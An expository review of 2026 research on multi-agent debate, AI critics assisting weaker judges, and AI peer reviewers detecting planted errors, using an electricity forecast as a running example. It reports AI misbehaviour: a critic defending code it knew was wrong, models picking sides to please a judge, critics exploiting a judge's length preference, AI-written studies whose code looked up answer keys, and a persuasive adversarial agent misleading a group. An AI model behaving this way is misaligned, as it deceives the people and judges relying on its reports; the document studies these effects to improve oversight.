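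Liu and colleagues tested the role of critique by training models to answer correctly after reading two candidate solutions, which often conflicted. For three models trained only to solve mathematics problems on their own, a round of discussion changed the vote's accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.8 points. After the extra training, discussion raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.9 points. This supports the theory, because the procedure stayed the same and only the models' skill at using it changed.

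*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer also rises on average if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence correlates with being right. But this weighting would also give more influence to an agent that is confident and wrong.

### How agreement spreads mistakes

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how quickly separate opinions merge. In groups of three copies of small open models, they compared discussion with letting each copy reconsider alone for the same number of rounds. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, the three were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone.

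After three rounds of discussion, accuracy was about one percentage point higher than in the early vote for two of the models, with no clear gain for the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the agents reconsidered alone. An analyst who treats unanimity as a sign that an answer is safe to rely on would therefore be misled more often after a discussion.

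Groups that began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous settled on the majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Hao and colleagues tested the majority's influence directly by controlling how many of an agent's four peers were right. With no correct peer, agents were right 5.6% of the time. One correct peer raised this to 14.0%, two to 61.2% and three to 89.2%. If only one model in a group notices that the electricity forecast treats a single boom year as a trend, it probably won't convince the others.

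Groups therefore often lose correct answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), which studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, found gaps of up to 32.3% between how often a team produced a correct answer and how often it kept one. Choi and colleagues tried preserving every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, which raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, but the result shows how much accuracy could improve with a better way of recognising correct answers.

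Making agents less willing to change their answers is not enough, because the majority is often right. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), agents with a correct minority answer switched to a wrong majority answer in 22.5% to 51.4% of cases, depending on the benchmark, while agents with a wrong minority answer switched to a correct majority answer in 65.2% to 79.3% of cases. Hao and colleagues found no detectable gain in accuracy from an intervention that discouraged both kinds of change. The method in *Group Perspective Matters*, which adjusts which agents influence one another during the discussion, reduced the harmful changes and increased the helpful ones.

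Some agents give in without any argument. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's psychology experiments, in which people went along with a group's plainly wrong answers. Models first answered questions alone, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" After a model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. The share of agents that switched to it ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. With only one peer, at most 10% switched.

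Ni and Zou then examined the models' internal activity. In three of the four models, agents that had switched still clearly represented the original country, although nobody had mentioned it. So an agent can state the group's answer while still computing the premise of its own earlier answer. When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer from it, the share that gave in rose from 8% to 89%, so designers should probably keep each agent's first answer visible to it.

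The transcript is a poor guide to what changed an agent's answer. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading what their peers wrote, before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B agents changed their answers in discussion, this immediate answer already matched their final one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when they changed their answers after reconsidering alone. Much of the reasoning they wrote in discussion seems to have elaborated on a choice they had already made.

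Fierce disagreement can be equally misleading. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile instructions. Yet the models ended with the option they had started with in more than 92% of comparisons. These questions have no correct answers, so the result can't show whether the models should have changed their answers. But an analyst who asks for a tough debate may get more hostile language and still get the same conclusions.

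### One persuasive participant

In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) placed one adversarial agent in a group. The agent used only coherent, confident and misleading arguments, with no hidden commands or strange strings of text. The group's accuracy fell by 10–40%, and agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30%.

Adding agents or rounds did not reliably protect the group, and neither did simple defensive prompts. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) had already found that an adversary remained effective in larger groups and longer discussions. Kraidia and colleagues also report that two common ways of improving answers could strengthen the attack. Retrieving supporting documents and generating several versions of an argument to keep the best one both made flawed arguments look more credible.

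This seems to conflict with Ni and Zou's finding that a single peer rarely changes an agent's answer. The results probably differ because Ni and Zou's peer only stated an answer, while Kraidia and colleagues' adversary argued for one. When Batra and colleagues separated the reasoning in a message to Qwen3.5-9B from the answer, the reasoning had about twice as much influence. Ko, Shin and colleagues likewise found in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* that longer arguments and more capable opponents made an agent deciding for a group less accurate.

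Models can be swayed by a less accurate member of the group even when no member is dishonest. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed what was wrong with plants in photographs. Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its own verdict. Grok revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, though it was among the least accurate of the three.

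### When an exchange finds a better answer

The most encouraging results come from optimisation modelling, which turns a problem described in words into equations that a program called a solver can solve. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents Agora-Opt, a system in which one team of agents runs on GPT-4o and another on DeepSeek-V3. Each team writes equations and code, then runs the solver. If their results differ, each team reads the other's work and revises its own, for up to three rounds.

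Lin and colleagues credit the first round with raising accuracy on one benchmark, ComplexLP, from 54.1% to 79.3%, but their other tables don't support this. In those tables, 54.1% is the score of GPT-4o alone, without the team structure or the system's memory of solved problems. The GPT-4o team with that memory scores 79.3% before any exchange, and the full system scores 81.1%. The exchange therefore seems to add about two points, and the memory seems to add much more.

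Results on a harder benchmark, OPT-Principled, give better evidence that the discussion itself helps. The two teams scored 32% and 63% separately, and 70% after discussion. When a judge model instead chose between the two finished answers, accuracy was 52% or 59%, depending on the judge. Both teams were initially wrong on 34% of the problems, and discussion led them to the right answer on almost a quarter of these. Voting or choosing between their original answers could not have done this, because both were wrong.

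In a problem from another benchmark, the teams had to find the cheapest way to mix two brands of paint. DeepSeek's team allowed fractions of a can and got a cost of $68.06, while GPT-4o's team required whole cans and got $78.00. After the first exchange the teams swapped positions, and GPT-4o's team switched because the other team's cost was lower. By the third round, comparing their work had exposed the assumption about cans that neither team had stated, and both had settled on whole cans, the correct reading.

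The solver helps because it gives the agents something to examine besides one another's opinions. But it can't catch every bad assumption, such as that a shop sells half a can of paint. Some of the improvement may also come from the teams having another attempt. A comparison with a judge that picks between finished answers can't rule this out, and Hao and colleagues found that reconsidering alone helped as much as discussion.

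When discussion helps, the first round seems to provide most of the benefit. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests of groups of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat. These mixed groups overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for groups of identical models. Even so, the mixed groups scored about one point lower than a vote among the same models with the same number of answers.

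Larger models may benefit more from discussion. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that consensus generally worked better than voting for models with at least 30 billion parameters, while voting worked better for models with about 8 billion. Many of the experiments that found harm from discussion used small models, so they may overstate the risk for the strongest models of late 2026.

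For the electricity forecast, discussion is most likely to help with errors that the other models can verify once pointed out, such as a server count that includes the same machines twice. It is less likely to settle how quickly chips will become more efficient. In either case, an analyst should save the models' first answers, because separate estimates of 50%, 100% and 110% growth show how uncertain the forecast is, even if the models later agree on "about double".

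## What a critic adds to a judge's verdict

In a multi-agent discussion, a model that notices a mistake has to persuade the other models, and it usually fails if they outnumber it. In judged debate, it only has to persuade the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested how much a critic helps by showing weak judges the answers of stronger models, with and without a critic. Their forum post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, explains that a critic might help because, as in the 2018 debate proposal, a judge who can't evaluate a whole answer may still be able to check one specific point.

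### One criticism, from critic to verdict

In one of the transcripts, the proposer has written a program that takes a number of points and a target total. It must connect the points into a tree so that the sizes of all the branches add up to the target, or answer "No" if that is impossible. For three points, the smallest possible total is 5. But the program answers "No" only when the target is smaller than the number of points, so given three points and a target of 3, it answers "Yes" and prints a tree whose total is 5. A judge who saw only the program approved it after tracing the examples in the problem statement, which all work.

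The critic tried five inputs. One of them, two points with a total of 2, was impossible, but the critic marked it as possible, found no bug and said it agreed with the proposer. While preparing its next speech, it worked out that two points always give a total of 3, so the program would fail. The rules forbade it to change its position, so it decided it had to keep defending the program and told the judge that the solution was "fundamentally correct".

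The judge then tried three points and a total of 3, traced the program step by step, and rejected both the program and the critic's approval of it. It also pointed out the critic's mistake about two points. The critic may have helped by drawing attention to a suspicious input, even though its conclusion was wrong. Elasky and colleagues say the critic argued against the program in this debate, but the full transcript shows the critic defending it.

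In a similar case involving a grid puzzle, the critic noticed that one quarter of the proposed grid was an exact copy of the input, but then argued against its own objection and agreed with the proposer. The judge returned to the objection, decided that none of the worked examples contained the input twice, and rejected the grid.

In a third debate, the critic rightly rejected a faulty program but misread it, claiming that it multiplied the input by four. The program actually rounds the input up to a power of two before multiplying. The judge saw that the critic's claim was false, checked the program against a formula from the proposer's own argument, and approved it with 99% confidence. For an input of 10, the program prints 64, but the right answer is 56. An analyst could make the same mistake by dismissing a reviewer's muddled objection to the electricity forecast and then treating the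 forecast as sound.

### How the experiment worked

Each debate begins with the proposer's answer. The critic reads it, reasons about it and says whether it agrees. The proposer and critic then give two rounds of speeches, speaking simultaneously in each round so that neither sees the other's speech for that round before giving its own. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the speeches, and decides whether the answer is right. Both debaters can win, for instance when the answer is right and the critic agrees with it.

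Elasky and colleagues compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. They also ran a shorter version of each format. The judge saw only the answer in the shorter consultancy, and also saw the critic's first statement in the other.

The code task used 976 problems from programming competitions, and hidden test cases determined which programs were correct. The logic task used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which a model sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every square is right. In each of the five pairings, one model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged.

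| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% |

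Accuracy would be a misleading score for these judges. If 74 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 74% accurate and never catches a mistake. Elasky and colleagues used *macro-F1* instead, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores. Each score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

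The F1 score for right answers counts approved right answers as hits, approved wrong answers as false alarms, and rejected right answers as misses. The score for wrong answers counts rejected wrong answers as hits, rejected right answers as false alarms, and approved wrong answers as misses. The judge that approves everything gets 0.85 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of only 0.43. A judge that approves 70 of the 74 right answers and rejects 16 of the 26 wrong ones gets 0.91 and 0.70, for a macro-F1 of 0.80.

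A judge can raise its macro-F1 slightly just by rejecting answers more often. To measure this effect for the larger Qwen pairing, *When does debate help a weak judge?* calculates what random guessing would score at each judge's approval rate. The score is 0.498 at the debate judge's rate and 0.487 at the consultancy judge's rate. This difference of about 0.01 is far smaller than the gain from debate.

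### Where debate helped

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with both the larger Qwen models and Gemini, and by 15.7 with Opus. The gain with the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions, and they consider this the safer estimate. Debate made no detectable difference with gpt-oss (+1.4 points) or the smaller Qwen models (−0.2), though the test could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points.

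The next table shows how often each judge was wrong, and how often the critic was wrong when it first agreed or disagreed.

| Pairing | Judge, answer only | Critic | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 22% | 11% | 20% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 24% | 9% | 19% | 8% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 37% | 22% | 30% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 17% | 20% | 18% | 17% |
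| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 25% | 24% | 24% | 22% |

Most of debate's improvement over consultancy came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. With Gemini, the judge approved a wrong answer in 18.3% of all cases after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. The rate fell by a similar amount for the larger Qwen and Opus pairings, while mistaken rejections of right answers changed by less than three percentage points. Reducing wrong approvals matters for training because a judge who approves a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

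A proposer's defence by itself helped the Opus judge recognise right answers but also made wrong ones more convincing. When the judge saw only the answer, it rejected a right one in 21.0% of cases and approved a wrong one in 16.0%. After it heard the proposer's defence, mistaken rejections fell to 2.5% but mistaken approvals rose to 27.7%. A second consultant defending an answer of its own did not reliably help on the two Qwen pairings where the researchers tried it.

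The benefit also depends on how weak the judge is. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model that was already debating, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions as well, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be chance. The gain shrank because the stronger judge did much better without a critic, while the score after debate barely changed. So an analyst who can already use the best available model to judge a report may gain little by adding an equally strong critic.

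### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the three successful pairings and the others. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer. The larger Qwen, Gemini and Opus critics made far fewer mistakes than their judges, while the gpt-oss critic made more and the smaller Qwen critic did about as well as its judge. The critic solved more problems than the judge in all five pairings, so being the stronger problem-solver isn't enough.

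The other condition is that the judge must check the criticism instead of summarising it. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the code with a test input. In the successful pairings, judges checked in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge checked in 61% to 67% of cases without a critic and 25% to 53% with one. No person verified these labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a drop as large as gpt-oss's.

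In all five pairings, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the experiment can't show which matters more or whether one would be enough. The successful pairings also used the more capable models, and five pairings are too few to separate the effect of the conditions from that of general ability. Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis and suggest testing them before deployment. A company could do this with old reports whose errors it already knows, by comparing the critic's verdicts with those of the judge alone and reading to see whether the judge checks what the critic tells it.

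Telling a judge to check an answer does not ensure that it checks well. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked. The larger Qwen judge overruled them, citing a bug in one line that the previous line prevents. The judge's instructions required an independent check and a concrete failing input, which may have encouraged it to invent one. Simpler instructions helped this judge when it had no critic, but lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format.

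In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within three points of the critic's own, so a user could have accepted the critic's verdict without a judge and got almost the same results. That would be risky with a critic that had learned to win. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), critics trained without length limits won by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Elasky and colleagues prompted their critics rather than training them, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* calls the format "non-adversarial". The results are therefore better evidence about how to review a draft than about whether a judge can resist a model trying to mislead it. They also come only from AI judges, and Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's judgements but had mixed effects on those of weaker models.

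Automated tests can also mark answers incorrectly. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges who saw a debate approved 90% of the answers that the tests marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues attribute this result to faults in the benchmark. One task describes a series of dates that includes both the first and last day, so a series from 1 to 10 January should have ten entries, but the test accepts only nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge approved, so the benchmark marked all three wrong. An AI review of the debates and tests found problems in 57% of the tasks.

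Research reports have no hidden tests, and a right conclusion can rest on bad reasoning. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of the main experiment partly for this reason. In a trial run, a critic accepted a crucial unproved step in a solution whose final number was correct. It is still unknown whether critics would help as much with a forecast as with a program.

### Longer exchanges and stronger critics

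Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. The shorter version was also cheaper, at about 2 cents per problem with the larger Qwen models (excluding the original answer), compared with 6 cents for a full debate. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which this experiment did not test.

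Choosing better criticism might help more than lengthening the exchange. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* tested this on 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and computer-checkable proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer. A weaker model, acting as the judge, read every answer with each of its critiques and estimated the probability that the answer was right. To strengthen the proposer, the researchers took groups of about ten answers and kept the one the judge rated highest. To strengthen the critic, they kept the critique that lowered the judge's rating most. This selection approximates training, which also favours outputs that win, but takes less compute.

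Without a critic, choosing the programs the judge liked best lowered accuracy, because it favoured programs that fooled the judge. Adding an ordinary critic countered this. Replacing that critic with the strongest of ten made essentially no further difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. The test had so few questions that it could have missed a small benefit, and Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive.

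The ordinary critic's results in this test were also better than a single critique would produce, because the researchers averaged the judge's ratings over many critiques of each answer. A follow-up analysis posted with the results found that averaging had a large effect, while picking the strongest critique had little effect in most cases. A company that pays for one review of each report shouldn't expect the same benefit.

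One of Arcadia's examples shows how a critique can convince a judge with a faulty argument. A program used a formula to predict how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, the formula gives 6. The true value is 5, since the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four steps on average. A weak critique also gave 6 and so found no error, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. A stronger critique gave the true value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The stronger critique was right to reject the formula, but its counterexample was wrong too. It still convinced the judge, which had to answer yes or no without writing out any reasoning.

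Unlike Elasky and colleagues, Arcadia found that rebuttals affected accuracy, raising it on programming and puzzles and lowering it on proofs. The two results may differ because the critics had different instructions. Arcadia told its critic to attack every answer, so correct answers needed a defence, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with them.

### Invented faults

Researchers used models as critics for human evaluators before most of this work on AI judges. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own summaries were harder to criticise. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. The critics helped people find real bugs but also invented some, which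 could mislead a person who would otherwise have judged the code correctly. Teams of a person and a critic reported fewer invented bugs than critics alone.

Invented faults were still a problem in 2026. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, critics objected to a right answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of code debates but only 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle debates. About 15% of the larger Qwen critic's objections to programs were mistaken, as were a third of the smaller one's. One critic simulated a correct program but left out a line that updates a counter, and got the wrong result. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same simulation.

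Elasky and colleagues think critics invent more faults in code because a false account of what a program does looks plausible to anyone who isn't running it. A false claim about a grid is easier to expose. False criticisms of reports probably also vary in how easy they are to expose. If a critic says that the electricity forecast misquotes a source, the analyst can check the source, but may have to trust the critic if it says that the forecast's method exaggerates growth.

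### Whether to assign the critic a side

In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, critics that were free to agree approved between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers, depending on the pairing. Arcadia's critic, like Doocy at Bracket22, had to attack everything. Its prompt included the line "You are forbidden from conceding." This kept it from approving wrong answers, but also from telling the judge when an answer was right.

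Research on human groups suggests that assigned opposition is better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared groups that worked towards consensus with groups that used devil's advocacy, in which some members are assigned to attack a proposal. The groups with devil's advocates produced better recommendations, although members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the result. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) later found that people who sincerely disagreed did more to stimulate good solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate.

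An AI critic may give the same answer every time it is asked a question, even though it has no convictions in the ordinary human sense. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured a model's beliefs by this consistency. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, five times each and then in reworded form. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, then had the models debate both sides before a weaker judge.

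Models won more often when they defended what they believed, which fits the human research. But when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the arguments against the model's beliefs higher, especially for clarity and relevance. The questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show which kind of argument would lead a judge to the truth. A critic arguing against its own view might still write the more useful review if a clear objection helps the analyst more than a persuasive one.

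A model that can choose its side won't necessarily argue for what it believes. Before some of the debates, the researchers described to the model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its beliefs, then asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the side that would suit the judge. Similarly, a critic might approve the electricity forecast because it knows its reader is keen to invest in data centres.

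When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second, because that debater could answer the other's latest argument and had the last word. An analyst who reads a report and then a critique of it may give the critique too much weight for the same reason.

A company could ask the critic to say first whether it thinks the report is right, without knowing what the reader hopes to hear, and then to write the strongest case against the report whatever its verdict. The analyst would get an objection to every report and a sign of how seriously to take it. The critic should also be free to withdraw its verdict, so that a model that finds a bug halfway through, as one did in the tree debate, can report it. None of these experiments compares assigned and freely chosen positions on the same set of answers, so whether this arrangement would catch more errors remains untested.

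## Which errors AI reviewers catch in finished research

Research papers, unlike programming problems, have no hidden tests to check an AI reviewer's verdict against. Researchers instead plant errors in papers and count how many the AI reviewers find, or compare AI reviews with those of human experts. Academic papers combine data, citations and judgement, like analysts' reports, so these evaluations come closer than programming problems to measuring what a check would catch before an analyst's report is published.

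### Planted errors

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types: misdescribed sources, inconsistent numbers, faulty equations, and general faults such as typos, contradictions and references to evidence that doesn't exist. Nearly every altered copy contained one error of each type, and the errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

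Twelve AI systems reviewed the altered copies and a clean copy of each paper. Three models from different companies then voted on whether each review had found the planted errors. A human who checked the votes for one paper agreed with 127 of 132. In the other five cases, the models had counted an error as found when the human thought the review had missed it, so the published rates may be slightly too high.

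The table shows the percentage of planted errors that seven of the systems found, with astrophysics first and machine learning second.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Equations | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
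| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, detailed prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

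When the prompt only asked for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini. A detailed prompt of nearly 6,000 words narrowed the gap. A shorter prompt that mainly named the four types of error gave most of the same improvement, but in astrophysics 17% to 27% of the single models' objections to clean papers were false with this prompt, compared with 3% to 6% with the detailed one.

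Skepthical, the team's own tool, uses specialist agents to retrieve cited papers, run calculations and read for general faults. It found more errors than any other reviewer in astrophysics, but in machine learning it did no better than GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt. A Skepthical review cost $2.41 per paper, compared with an average of $0.55 for a single model with the detailed prompt.

*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) reports less encouraging results from 200 articles in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. With one methodological or statistical flaw planted in each article, four models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Yet the models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews of the original articles. Some of these recommendations may have been fair, since published articles can have serious weaknesses. But the models can't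 all be right, because one recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another did so for all of them.

### What it takes to expose an error

These overall rates combine errors that a careful reader could see at once with ones that no reader could see, so it is more useful to sort errors by the evidence a reviewer would need to find them.

| Evidence needed | Example from an electricity forecast |
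|---|---|
| The report's own text | The summary says that use will double, but the main table shows growth of 60% |
| The cited source | The report gives a figure for 2030 that its source gives for 2035 |
| The code and data | The spreadsheet counts some servers twice |
| Information outside the file | The analyst tried five methods and reported only the one with the highest growth |

AI reviewers do best on errors that can be found from the text alone. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in papers, including a claimed 200-fold speed-up from 13 hours to 6 minutes. Thirteen hours divided by 200 is about 4 minutes, so a reader can find the mistake with simple arithmetic. The best systems in each field found 91% of the planted numerical errors.

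In the machine learning papers, AI reviewers found 71% of typos and other cosmetic faults on average, but only 45% of a more serious group of errors. This group included contradictions between methods and results and appeals to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper. For example, one planted sentence mentioned "preliminary checks" that the paper never reports. Similarly, an electricity forecast could say that interviews with data centre operators support its figures, without describing the interviews.

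Being able to run calculations helped Claude Opus find 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors and 16 points more of the faulty equations in astrophysics. But it ran them only when the detailed prompt told it what to check. With the same tools and the one-sentence prompt, it wrote no programs and found fewer errors than it did without tools.

On the clean papers, fewer than 10% of most systems' objections were clearly false. But among the stronger systems, 30% of objections to equations were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general faults. Part of Skepthical decided which objections to equations were false, which may have favoured Skepthical. No human checked the false-alarm rates.

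### Opening the cited source

Without opening any sources, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus found 58% of the citation errors in machine learning and about 20% in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models knew the machine learning literature better. By their count, 14 of the 45 machine learning errors were also easy to reject from general knowledge, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with 4 of the 45 in astrophysics.

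Skepthical has to retrieve the cited papers, and its results were similar in both fields. Claude Opus with tools could also download papers, but never did so in astrophysics. Analysts' reports often rely on new or confidential documents that no model saw in training, so the astrophysics results are probably a better guide to how a reviewer would handle such reports. A company that wants citations checked should require the reviewer to retrieve the cited sources.

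Even so, Skepthical missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics, usually because it never chose to check the faulty claim. Checking every citation would take more compute but would remove this source of failure.

*ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a paper-writing system that sensibly divides checking between ordinary code and a model. Code checks that each quotation appears in the source's abstract, and a model judges whether the source supports the claim. If a model objects to a sentence, code checks that the sentence is in the paper. This prevents objections to invented sentences, though an objection can still be wrong.

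### Running the code

A paper can describe a sound method that its authors never carried out. The largest test of whether AI reviewers catch this comes from an experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 936 AI agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, mostly about small language models, and publishing their code and data. In the final week, some agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for a total of $52.65.

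The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which stated the limitation. The referees couldn't distinguish drafts that disclosed the limitation from drafts that hid it.

When the AI referees ran out of credit, the journal's editor, also an AI agent, read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each. In one, a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A manuscript that described only the intended method would not reveal any of these faults.

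The code and data can also show which criticisms matter. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the published data. Of the 156 criticisms labelled major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 labelled minor. An author who addressed only the major criticisms would have missed those 24, and about half of the criticisms they did address would not have overturned the conclusion.

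Recomputing a result doesn't show that the author has interpreted it correctly. Agents that audited the main findings reproduced every claim they tested from the saved output. But one study presented a graph of a "collapse" in AI self-improvement that actually showed thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests. A reviewer could reproduce that graph exactly without noticing the mistake.

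### What the file doesn't contain

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents data from the same US health survey and opposite goals. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to use defensible methods but could choose which people to include and which other factors to adjust for, and each reached its assigned conclusion.

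The first agent estimated that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower on a scale that runs to 27, a statistically significant result (p = 0.0006). The second agent's estimate was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.050 to +0.060 points for the same increase. The two estimates are compatible, although Fa and Culjak call the conclusions conflicting. The second agent's interval includes the first estimate, so its analysis was too imprecise to rule out the tiny effect that the first agent reported.

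A reviewer who saw only one of these reports might find nothing wrong with its numbers. A reviewer with the data could try other reasonable analysis choices, and Fa and Culjak recommend having an agent do this before publication. But without an experiment, reanalyzing the survey can't show whether vitamin D protects people from depression or whether depressed people spend less time in the sun.

Reviewers also need outside knowledge to judge whether a study matters. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that humans made 80% of the comments about a paper as a whole, such as that it only combines two existing models, and AI systems made 20%. The AI systems were better suited to listing specific faults. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) found that, for 2,000 papers about language and machine learning, the newest GPT and Claude models took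 about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for humans. Many of these criticisms were about technical details that had little to do with the paper's main contribution. A reviewer like this might question the rounding in an appendix to the electricity forecast without asking whether the largest planned data centres will ever be connected to the grid.

### What a clean review is worth

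If a critic reads a report and doesn't object to a claim, the claim is more likely to be right, but how much more depends on the critic. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 20% of a report's claims are wrong, and that the critic flags 60% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 claims, the critic flags 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. That leaves 80 unflagged claims, of which 8 are wrong:

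$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.80} = 10\%$$

A claim that survives this critic is half as likely to be wrong as before. Now add a second critic with the same rates, whose verdicts are independent of the first one's. Both critics miss a wrong claim only 16% of the time, and both pass a right claim 81% of the time:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4^2}{0.2 \times 0.4^2 + 0.8 \times 0.9^2} = \frac{0.032}{0.680} = 4.7\%$$

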